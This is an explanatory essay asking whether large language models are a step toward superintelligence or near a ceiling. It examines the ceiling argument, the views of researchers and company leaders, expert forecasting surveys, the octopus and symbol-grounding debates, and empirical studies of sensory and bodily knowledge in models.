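# Are large language models a first step toward superintelligence, or close to the last step of AI development?

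## The question and the argument for a ceiling

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one, as do its main rivals. Researchers disagree about where such systems lead, and people who built the technology are on both sides. Some think these systems are near their limit, because they learned from writing and have no body, senses or social life. Others think these systems are already on the way to superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

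### How developers make a system such as ChatGPT

Work begins with pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code) and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula then scores those guesses against the tokens that really came:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

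Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right token. A right token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise $L$ a lot. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower $L$. The network learns grammar and geography as far as they help with the prediction, without being taught them directly. Researchers found that $L$ falls along a smooth curve as the network, the data and the computing power grow together. These scaling laws let companies forecast the gain from a bigger model before they paid for it.

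A freshly pretrained network only continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore have people, and increasingly other AI models, rate its answers, then adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, explained the usual procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem. Only the finished solution is graded, and that grade is used to train every step. In mathematics or programming, a checking program can give the grade, so the training signal need not come from human writing. Sutskever thought, based on what people post online, that companies had begun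 to use more computing power for this stage than for pretraining.

Most current systems also train on images, and some on sound and video. Developers connect them to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A model that works in repeated steps, using tools and seeing the result of each step, is called an agent. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a news article in Transformer about rivals to language models, notes that the weights stay frozen after training. The network therefore doesn't learn from a day's work as a person does.

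In 2020 "language model" meant a system like OpenAI's GPT-3, pretrained only on text. The systems called language models in 2026 have also trained on images, practised on graded problems and used tools. Whether language models are close to a limit depends a good deal on which kind one means. The objection that a language model has only read text is correct for GPT-3 but needs restating for its successors. Sceptics see each addition as an admission that text was not enough, while optimists see the same network with more training.

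### Superintelligence and the Singularity

The definition of superintelligence given above concerns performance and doesn't specify what the machine must know at the start. Sutskever prefers to define superintelligence by learning. He agreed with Patel's suggestion that he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than a finished mind that already can. He compared it to a very bright fifteen-year-old who knows little and is eager to start. By this definition, a language model with frozen weights is not superintelligent, however much it knows.

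Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It means roughly human-level ability across the whole range of intellectual work. Most surveys are about AGI, but the definition varies from survey to survey.

Superintelligence could arrive without a Singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Patel described a case in which many copies of one model learn different jobs and pool what they have learned. The result would be superintelligent in effect, since people cannot combine their knowledge that way, even though no copy would have rewritten its own software.

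### The argument and its premises

The ceiling argument runs as follows.

1. Large language models learn from text.
2. Text leaves out much of what people get from perception, from having a body and from social life.
3. Superintelligence needs what text leaves out.
4. More text and more computing power will not supply it.

If all four hold, language models will stall below superintelligence, and perhaps below human level.

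AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, carefully defends the claim that text leaves things out. Its chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, argues that writers state facts but skip the mundane knowledge they assume every reader shares. Video has a related defect, since watching does not teach an agent how to act. A passive learner typically picks up correlations, whereas an agent that acts can guess at a cause, test the guess and revise it. The same passage concedes that embodiment is a sufficient basis for learning about causes "but not strictly necessary". If acting and seeing the consequences is what matters, an agent might learn in a simulated world, and perhaps also on a computer where it writes programs and watches them fail. People who argue for a ceiling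 often fail to distinguish having a body from learning by interaction.

Sutskever offered one piece of evidence that superintelligence might need something that text omits. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions work somewhat like what machine-learning researchers call a value function, which estimates how well one is doing long before the final result. If so, human competence depends partly on something that evolution built in. This is a single case told from memory, and Sutskever did not rule out that a model could learn an equivalent from pretraining.

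He also gave a reason to doubt the premise. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution may explain why people see and move well. But people also learn mathematics and programming from far less data than a model needs, and our distant ancestors needed neither skill. So the human advantage in these skills probably comes from a better way of learning rather than from having a body.

Self-driving cars support the same conclusion. The *Transformer* article's author got a driving licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while cars from the company Waymo have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Waymo's cars have sensors and drive on real streets, yet they need vastly more practice than a teenager, so a lack of perception cannot be the only reason machines learn slowly.

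### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Language models cannot get there" may mean that getting there is impossible in principle, because no amount of text contains the missing information. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, came close to this view two months after ChatGPT's release. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2023) called ChatGPT's architecture "totally incapable of general intelligence at the human level or beyond", partly because it lacks symbol grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for.

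A weaker claim, which Goertzel's essay also allows, is that the route exists but is hopelessly inefficient. Some philosophers of language since Saussure have held that the structure of the world is implicit in the relations between words, and Goertzel allowed that this might be true of a nearly infinite body of text. But he denied that the methods of 2023 could extract it. His evidence was the nonsense that models then produced. Asked to complete a letter puzzle (if abc becomes abd, what does xyz become?), GPT-3 had answered xye, which follows no sensible rule. Later models can overturn evidence of this sort. He also predicted that by the mid to late 2020s the enthusiasm for language models would look quaint. The *Transformer* article, written in 2026, found "little hard evidence" that scaling would stop working any time soon.

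In the mildest version of the argument, language models will fall short only until engineers add other components, such as lasting memory, a way to keep learning, and perhaps senses or a separate model of the physical world. Goertzel also held this view, writing that such networks "could form part of an AGI, sure – but not the main cognitive part". This version concedes that language models are a step and not an end. People who accept it can still disagree about how much engineers must add, and whether the language model will remain central or become one part among several.

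### Who holds what

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known critic of the idea that large language models will lead to superintelligence. In early 2025 he told AFP that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025), which leaves open that they could be part of the solution. He sounded harsher a year later in the *Financial Times*. According to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026), he called language models a dead end for superintelligence because they are constrained by language and do not understand the physical world. He has since started a company to build models that learn from video and other sensory data instead.

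Sutskever's doubt comes from how models learn, not from their lack of bodies. He says they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model can excel in programming contests, yet when asked to fix a bug it can introduce a second one, and when told about the second it can bring back the first. He compares it to a student who has practiced 10,000 hours for one competition and has little to show outside it. He also notes that the supply of pretraining data is finite, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Current methods, he said, "will go some distance and then peter out". Yet he takes the human brain as proof that the missing learning principle exists, and he expects a system that learns as well as a person, and therefore soon surpasses people, in 5 to 20 years.

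François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, said in 2024 that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark this October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet's complaint about wasted effort assumes that progress toward AGI is possible, so it too is a claim about the route.

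On the other side, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, bases his case on the scaling laws. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if they hold "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that progress had sped up so sharply since about the summer that companies must slow it down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view.

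Amodei and Sutskever contradict each other less than the slogans suggest, because "scaling" has changed its meaning. In an essay of January 2026, Amodei described "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the ups and downs of public mood. Lockwood, a computing specialist, quoted the passage in his public notes and commented that it reinterprets the scaling laws, just as engineers kept reinterpreting Moore's law, the rule about the doubling of transistors on a chip, so that it would still hold. The curve stays smooth while its source changes, from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and then perhaps to something else. Sutskever finds it unclear whether a new training method counts as scaling or as a better use of the same computers. If it counts as scaling, Amodei could be right about the curve and Sutskever right that pretraining has run its course.

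All of them also have a stake in the answer. Forecasts of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, as *Fortune* observed. LeCun and Sutskever run companies whose appeal to investors depends on the current method falling short. Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion by the time he spoke to Patel.

### Surveys and forecasts

Researchers with less at stake lean toward the doubters, judging by the survey AAAI ran for its 2025 report. About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. But the question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and asked only about scaling, so a respondent who expected AGI from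 a language model with a better memory could also have answered "unlikely". Respondents also chose which themes to answer: 31% took the one on embodied AI and 36% the one on *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the figure is 76% of some 150 to 170 people. The survey also dates from early 2025 at the latest, before most of the systems now in use.

In the embodied AI theme, 75% of respondents agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. However, these respondents had chosen to answer questions about embodiment, and calling it important is a much weaker claim than calling it necessary.

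*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 with its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming that it happens. Superforecasters answered 80% and 2047.

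Strictly, then, the panelists predicted their colleagues' future opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised its first report after critics objected to how it presented another question of this type (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*). The definition also leaves out physical work, so a body could matter to the forecast only if thinking requires one. The question doesn't specify a method, so a panelist could answer 2050 whether they expected language models to get there slowly or something else to replace them.

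There is some evidence that the panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, the testing organisation METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had expected the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours to take more than eight months, and most of it appeared in METR's measurements within three weeks, though one benchmark proves little about AGI.

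Even so, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted in the project's first year that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Specialist forecasters have shifted their dates more. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their AGI dates later during 2025 and brought them forward in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made its own dates slightly earlier again.

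### What would count for and against each premise

The claim that language models learn only from text is already false of the leading systems, which also learn from images and graded practice. It is still unclear how much of their ability comes from text. If a model lost little when its developers left out the images and graded practice, that would suggest that its ability comes mainly from text. The evidence would point the other way if the model lost most of its skill without them, or if a model found by trial and error something that no text contained.

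The claim that text omits what perception, a body and social life supply would be best supported if text-only models kept failing at problems about space, force or other people's intentions that small children solve, no matter how much text they were trained on. It would be weakened if researchers showed that a text-only model had formed, and used, a working representation of a physical layout that its training text never explicitly described.

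The premise that superintelligence needs the omitted things is harder to test, because "nearly all intellectual work" covers so much. The premise would look strong if models stalled even in mathematics, where eyes and hands seem to matter least, and then improved once developers gave them sensory experience. A system without a body that outdid the best mathematicians would refute the premise for mathematics, but it might still fail at running a business. A system that did AI research better than its developers would be stronger evidence against the premise, because it might be able to build whatever it lacked.

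If the last premise is right, and more text and computing power will not help, then models trained at ten times the scale should make the same mistakes. It would count against the premise if scale alone closed a gap that sceptics had attributed to models' lack of a body. But companies usually change a model's size, data, practice problems and tools together, so a better score on a new release rarely shows which change produced it. A clean test would hold the training method fixed and vary only the scale.

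## What text alone can teach: the octopus argument and its tests

The best-known argument that text leaves out something essential is a story about an octopus. Bender and Koller (2020) told it in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), when the leading language models learned only from text. They wanted to show that such a model cannot learn what words mean, however much text it is trained on.

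### The story and the definition behind it

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict with great accuracy how B will answer A. It notices that "coconut" and "mango" appear in similar messages and guesses that one word can often replace the other. But it could not tell which word names which fruit if it were shown a real coconut and a real mango.

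Then O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O can manage small talk, because a chatty reply only has to be coherent. But then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks. O can't try the design, since it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it repeats something B often said in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept that, but in Bender and Koller's view she supplies all the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. O fails here, they argue, because the task requires mapping words accurately to things, as well as reasoning and some invention.

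Behind the story is a definition. Bender and Koller call any observable piece of language form: ink on a page, sounds, bytes. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language,

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. The relation contains a pair $(e,i)$ whenever expression $e$ can evoke intent $i$, and to understand $e$ is to recover $i$ from it. A listener does this with the help of conventional meaning, which is whatever an expression means in every context, plus a guess at what the speaker is up to. A second relation, $C \subseteq E \times S$, links each expression to its conventional meaning $s$, and $s$ too must connect to the world, for instance by being true or false of it. O receives a long list of $e$'s and never an $i$ or an $s$, so it has nothing from which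 to learn either relation.

If we accept the definition, the conclusion follows. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a paper on how researchers report the failures of language systems, accepts the proof under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", which no definition can guarantee. The argument for a ceiling depends on this prediction, because if a machine wrote correct proofs and sound business plans, it would matter little to its competitors whether it meant them.

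### Symbol grounding and the world scopes

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had already named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He illustrated it with someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn the language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains symbols with more symbols, so the search never ends. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols, and he proposed the ability to recognise and sort things through the senses. Even on his account, a mind that has grounded some words this way can learn many others from descriptions, as when someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

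Harnad was writing about the human mind. Many philosophers then agreed with Jerry Fodor that thinking is computation over symbols in an inner language. Harnad asked how those symbols could be about anything, as Gubelmann (2024) explains in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*. Harnad drew on John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment. Searle imagined himself in a room with rule books that let him write sensible answers to questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. People outside the room think he understands Chinese.

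Searle assumed that the machine would behave perfectly and argued that it still wouldn't understand. Bender and Koller expect the behaviour itself to break down eventually, which makes their claim easier to test. The difference also matters for robots. Some critics suggested giving the Chinese Room sensors and the ability to move. Gubelmann reports general agreement with the usual reply, that the sensor signals would just be more input the man inside cannot understand. If this reply is right, a robot understands no more than ChatGPT does, and the Chinese Room argument gives no reason to expect robots to overtake language models.

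*Experience Grounds Language*, a 2020 paper by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, took a more practical approach. It sorted the sources from which a machine might learn language into five "world scopes", each wider than the last: a curated collection of text, the written internet, perception, embodiment and social life. The paper argued that each wider scope makes it possible to learn some things that the narrower ones can't teach. GPT-3 was trained at the second scope, the written internet. Systems that train on images have some perception, and an agent that acts in a simulated world or on a computer has part of what embodiment offers. It is harder to judge whether any system has reached the social scope. Many people talk with ChatGPT and correct it, but its weights don't change during those conversations, and nobody can hold it to a promise.

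### How real models dealt with the bear

Bender and Koller typed A's plea into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 also failed at simple arithmetic, which they thought would defeat any pure language model. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen then put several of their prompts to GPT-3, which was much larger but still trained only to continue text. GPT-3 got the sums right, so the prediction about arithmetic, which was the easiest to check, failed within the year. After some coaxing, GPT-3 also gave reasonable advice about bears.

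The essay still defends the larger point. Bender and Koller meant the bear as an illustration, and Bender wrote in a conference discussion that she cared less about whether O could fool A than about what was missing from O's input. B can handle new situations, imagine what will happen next and guess what A needs. A model that partly reproduces park-service advice on bears has shown none of these abilities, and Branwen had to word his prompts carefully to get even that advice.

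But the same essay finds a flaw in the GPT-2 tests. O practises imitating B before taking over that job, whereas GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with a cry about a bear could easily go on as a story. A silly answer may only mean that the model was continuing the text as it was trained to do. Companies have since tuned their models on rated answers, and users now rarely need to coax sensible replies out of them.

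Other critics changed what O hears. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, world-class bear fighters who talk only about fending off bears with sticks. After listening to them for long enough, O could give A good advice without ever having encountered a stick. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, connect O to the transatlantic internet cable and let it read the world's web traffic for about twenty years. They also point out that very few people could tell A how to fight a bear, yet nobody concludes that the rest don't understand English.

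These replies show that O's failure could come from too little text, so the bear example alone cannot prove that O needs a different kind of data. The replies are weaker for things people seldom write down. *To Dissect an Octopus* discusses reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is unusual. As a result, text overrepresents black sheep, and "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". This is the data side of the gap that the AAAI report described. A very good learner might work out the bias and correct for it, as a historian does with a one-sided chronicle, but experiments are needed to show how far models manage this.

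It is hard to say what result would prove Bender and Koller wrong, because Koller held that unrestricted conversation will expose the form-only learner "eventually", without saying when. A 2025 study by Jones and Bergen found that language models passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The judges had only a few minutes, so Koller could ask for more time. The history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, would give him some reason to. In 2015 a panel asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the test would not be "the test we thought it was". Systems later scored above 90%, and researchers did find accidental clues in the questions. But someone who gives Morgenstern's answer to every success is no longer making a claim about what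 machines can do.

Bender and Koller's paper also describes a cleaner thought experiment, in which a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but has no compiler and no examples of what any program does. Here, a program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the model has never seen an output. The argument that the model therefore lacks access to meaning is persuasive as far as it goes. But little may be needed to supply what is missing, and in programming a model can get it without eyes or hands. Programmers write tests that state the expected result, tutorials print the output under the code, and developers now let models run their own programs and grade the results.

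### Whether a model means anything

Suppose O listens to the bear fighters and gives A excellent advice. We could still ask whether its messages mean anything. The octopus story conflates this question with whether O can give good advice. Gubelmann suggests separating them by asking whether the problem would disappear if theorists stopped thinking about the subject as they do. A system that gives fatal advice about bears would keep giving it, so its failure is an engineering problem. The worry that a flawless adviser means nothing by its words would disappear, and most of the philosophical replies address that worry.

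Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning does not require reference. They argue that a word's meaning lies largely in its role among other concepts. To know "uncle" is to know how it relates to "brother", "parent" and "child", and someone could know all that without ever meeting an uncle. They take the performance of language models as evidence that the models have learned such roles. The reply is convincing for "mortgage" or "prime number", where knowing the connections is nearly everything, but weaker for "sour". This suggests that text should teach some kinds of words better than others, and the studies described below found such a difference.

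Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that the grounding problem is real for language models, whose "symbols" are vectors, or lists of numbers, but they think the system's history can solve it. As Gubelmann summarises their case, people who know the world reward some of a model's answers and not others during reinforcement learning, and that causal history ties the model's internal states to things outside it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the history of the training text may be enough to give a model's words reference. People likewise refer to Aristotle through a chain of speakers that leads back to someone who knew him. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a network could begin to refer to bears late in its training with hardly any change in what it can tell anyone about them, which would make reference a poor guide to ability.

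Another reply to the octopus argument is that a network's internal structure might represent the world by matching it, as a metro map represents a city's railway because the lines between its dots match the lines between the stations. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus argument is strongest if only a causal or informational link to the world can ground a representation. If a matching structure can also ground one, a model trained on text might be able to represent the world. The match would matter only if the model used it to get answers right, which researchers have tested with planetary orbits, taxi routes and board games.

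*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives this idea a practical form. Language models turn words into vectors, and image models turn pictures into vectors. The paper reports that a precise mapping can link the two sets, so that a word's vector retrieves the right picture. An octopus that found this mapping could produce an image of a coconut from the islanders' word "coconut" without ever having seen one. It would first need image vectors from seeing other things, which Bender and Koller could fairly call extra data. But if a modest amount of visual experience is enough to ground a large vocabulary, as Harnad's zebra example suggests, then a language model's lack of experience is easier to fix than the octopus argument implies.

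In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argued that a "pure thinker", a being with no senses at all, is possible and could still think, for instance about mathematics. So the lack of senses does not by itself prove that a language model cannot think or understand. But the argument is only about what is possible, and it gives no reason to believe that ChatGPT is such a thinker. A being that can reason about numbers might also be unable to reason about physical things such as bears.

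Luciano Floridi and colleagues defended a less generous view in December 2025, using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. They argued that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People connected the words to the world when they wrote the texts, and the models rely on those connections. This seems a fair description of a model that only reads. The borrowed connections cover what people have already noticed and written about, so they might not be enough for a superintelligence, which would have to deal with things nobody has described. But a chemist learns new facts from an instrument by reading numbers on a screen, and a model can read the same numbers.

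Gubelmann argues that words don't need grounding, in the sense of a separate link to objects, because they get their meaning from the social norms that make some uses correct and others incorrect. He thinks grounding seems necessary only to people who picture language as a set of labels, or the mind as a machine working on inner symbols. If he is right, companies that spend money on grounding to give their models "real" meaning are wasting it, though they might still have good practical reasons to buy cameras.

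### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that intelligence requires grounding but argue that grounding doesn't require a body. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as the assignment of consistent, causal values to symbols, based on something outside the symbols. A body provides grounding, but they think a digital environment with stable rules can too. Bisk and colleagues had already allowed that embodiment could be virtual.

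They divide intelligence into four abilities. They think prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text superbly without it. Motivation does need grounding, because a pure predictor ranks continuations by likelihood, and something outside the text has to make one state of affairs better than another. To understand causes, an agent must act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs a signal for success and a way to improve, and programs that learned chess and Go by trial and error had both. They conclude that intelligence doesn't require a body, since none of the four abilities does.

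Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that it is not part of intelligence. Yet a superintelligence would have to design gearboxes and plan knee operations, so a system without physical intuition might be intelligent by their definition and still not be superintelligent. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably come from embodied systems first, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build. How hard depends on the field. Mathematics and programming already have consistent environments that cost little, while nobody has a good simulation of a kitchen.

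For the ceiling argument, the effect is to replace "no body" with "no environment that responds to what the model does".

### How much of the senses gets into text

Psychologists can measure what these arguments leave open. They ask people to rate thousands of words, such as "breakfast," by how strongly they experience the concept through taste, sight, or hand movements. Researchers can then ask a model the same questions, or test whether the ratings can be predicted from how people use the words in text.

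Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. Models agreed well with people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least on features related to moving the body. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features. This order is what we would expect from the world scopes, and it is good evidence that text-trained models miss something. The benefit of images is less certain, because commercial models that accept images also tend to be newer and larger.

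A Chinese study suggests that the text itself contains more than the models report. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 378 native speakers of Mandarin. Each word received scores from 0 to 5 on eleven dimensions: sight, hearing, taste, smell, touch, sensations inside the body, and movement of five parts of the body. For 2,859 of the words they also had vectors from a program trained purely on Chinese web pages and news. They then fitted a simple formula for each dimension $d$,

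$$\hat{y}_d = b_d + \mathbf{w}_d \cdot \mathbf{v},$$

which multiplies the numbers in a word's vector $\mathbf{v}$ by fixed weights $\mathbf{w}_d$ and adds them up to predict the human rating. They chose the weights on nine tenths of the words and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every word had had its turn.

The predictions ranked the words much as people had, with an average rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was highest for sight, at 0.78, and lowest for taste, at 0.39. People rated "breakfast" 3.6 for sight and 4.5 for taste, and the formula predicted 3.3 and 3.0. For comparison, the average correlation between Chen and colleagues' new ratings and an earlier set from other Mandarin speakers was also 0.62, on the words the two sets shared.

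The match with that yardstick makes the formula look better than it is, because human ratings guided the choice of its weights. O has no such ratings to learn from. So the study shows that ordinary language carries a good deal of information about sight and sound, and that a learner with some help can extract it, but not that a learner with only text would know which numbers stood for taste. The low score for taste is also hard to interpret, because more than 80% of the words got a taste rating below 1, and it's hard to rank words that barely differ.

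### The listing test and the rating test

Ratings test what a model can report when someone names the feature. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested which features models mention when nobody names them. They gave 21 models abstract nouns such as "justice", "theory" and "adventure", and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. The nouns were English translations of 293 words from an earlier German study in which people did the same task.

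Another AI model sorted every answer into one of four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, or verbal association. The comparison with people then took the form

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \mathrm{corr}_w\,(h_{wk},\, m_{wk}),$$

where $h_{wk}$ is the share of people's answers to word $w$ that fell in category $k$, and $m_{wk}$ is the model's share. The correlation runs across words, so it asks whether the model connects the same words with feeling or with the body as people do. A model that gave "theory" the bodily associations people give "adventure", and the reverse, could match the human totals and still score below zero.

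The best of the 21 models reached 0.37, while the researchers estimate that two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Their overall share of sensory answers was close to that of people, but they often gave those answers for different words. Larger and generally stronger models did not score reliably higher. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

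When the same models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and on this task the larger models did better. The models rate how strongly a word relates to emotion roughly as people do, but when asked what the word brings to mind, they give different words than people do. This contrast suggests that the models have much of the knowledge but don't use it unless asked about it directly.

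Chlapanis and colleagues found further support inside two small Gemma models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler features, to look for features that rise and fall with the human ratings. Gemma's sensory ratings were far below the human ceiling, yet for most dimensions, including sensory ones, the best internal feature correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. When the researchers turned up a "social" feature, the model's social answers increased by 14.7%, and turning up an "inner state" feature increased inner-state answers by 9.4%. They treat this as a check that they had labelled the features correctly, since turning up a feature does not close the gap. The features also responded to some unrelated words.

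Using an AI model to sort the answers does not explain the score of 0.37. When people re-sorted the answers of three leading models, the average score changed by only 0.014. But the ceiling of 0.97 is a demanding standard because it compares one crowd with another, and averaging over a crowd smooths out individual quirks. Each model answered ten times but is still one model, not a crowd, and a single person might also fall well short of 0.97. Still, pooling the models would probably not close the gap, since they resemble one another much more than they resemble people.

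The cause is also unsettled. Chlapanis and colleagues see the excess of verbal associations as a natural result of learning to predict words, and they doubt that more scale or better text will remove it. Exposure to pictures has not removed it, since the three models they examined most closely, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, accept images as well as text. But the excess may instead come from the way companies tune these systems to give neat, informative answers, because a neat answer to "justice" looks like a dictionary entry. Testing one network before and after that tuning would help separate the two explanations.

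### Sight learned from words

Other experiments show that learning from text can prepare a model to work with images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Junlin Han and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different mixtures of text, then attached a component that turns images into input the model can use. Models pretrained on text alone needed relatively little image training to become useful on visual tasks, so they must have already learned something relevant from text. Han and colleagues distinguished two abilities. The ability to reason about what is in a picture came mostly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept improving with more such text. The ability to perceive what is there came from a broad range of text and depended more on the image component and the later training with pictures. Text describing how things look was important, but adding more of it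 soon stopped helping.

So sceptics and optimists can both cite the study. Much of what people call visual intelligence is reasoning, which a model can practise on programs and proofs. Perception in the narrower sense benefited far less from extra text, as we would expect if text leaves things out.

People who have been blind from birth provide a human comparison. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people about the colours of real and invented objects. Blind participants agreed less with sighted ones about the colours of particular things. But they understood equally well how colour works, including why two fruits of one kind will probably match while two cars may not, and they applied this understanding to objects they had never heard of. Someone who learns about colour from conversation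 can therefore miss isolated facts, such as that bananas are yellow, and still learn the general theory. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models trained only on text also learn some of the structure of colour, such as which shades are close to each other.

The comparison is limited because a blind person lacks only one kind of experience. They still have touch, hearing, a body, and family and friends who correct misunderstandings, while the octopus has none of the islanders' experience to build on. Still, the colour studies weaken the common intuition that nobody can really understand a thing they have no sense for.

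### Whether different means less capable

All the rating and listing studies score a model by how closely it resembles people. That is the right measure for a psychologist who wants a model of the human mind, but it is only an indirect measure of whether these models' abilities have a ceiling, since a machine might think about justice in an odd way and still write a good legal brief. Chlapanis and colleagues note in their conclusion that nobody trained these models to be grounded as people are.

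Their own data suggest that the listing gap has not limited models so far. Among the 21 models, the associations of stronger general-purpose systems were no closer to people's than those of weaker ones. If the tasks on which those systems improved required humanlike associations, the stronger systems' associations should have been somewhat closer to people's. The result is still awkward for optimists, because it supports the premise that more text and computing power won't supply what is missing, though not the premise that superintelligence needs it.

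The gap could matter more in work that depends on how people feel or how things taste, such as writing a novel, comforting a patient or inventing a sauce. In a chat, a user can ask about feelings and get a sensible reply, but an agent working alone for hours has nobody to ask it such questions. It acts on whatever its network produces unprompted, which is closer to the listing test. The weakness on movement could cause problems sooner, in robots.

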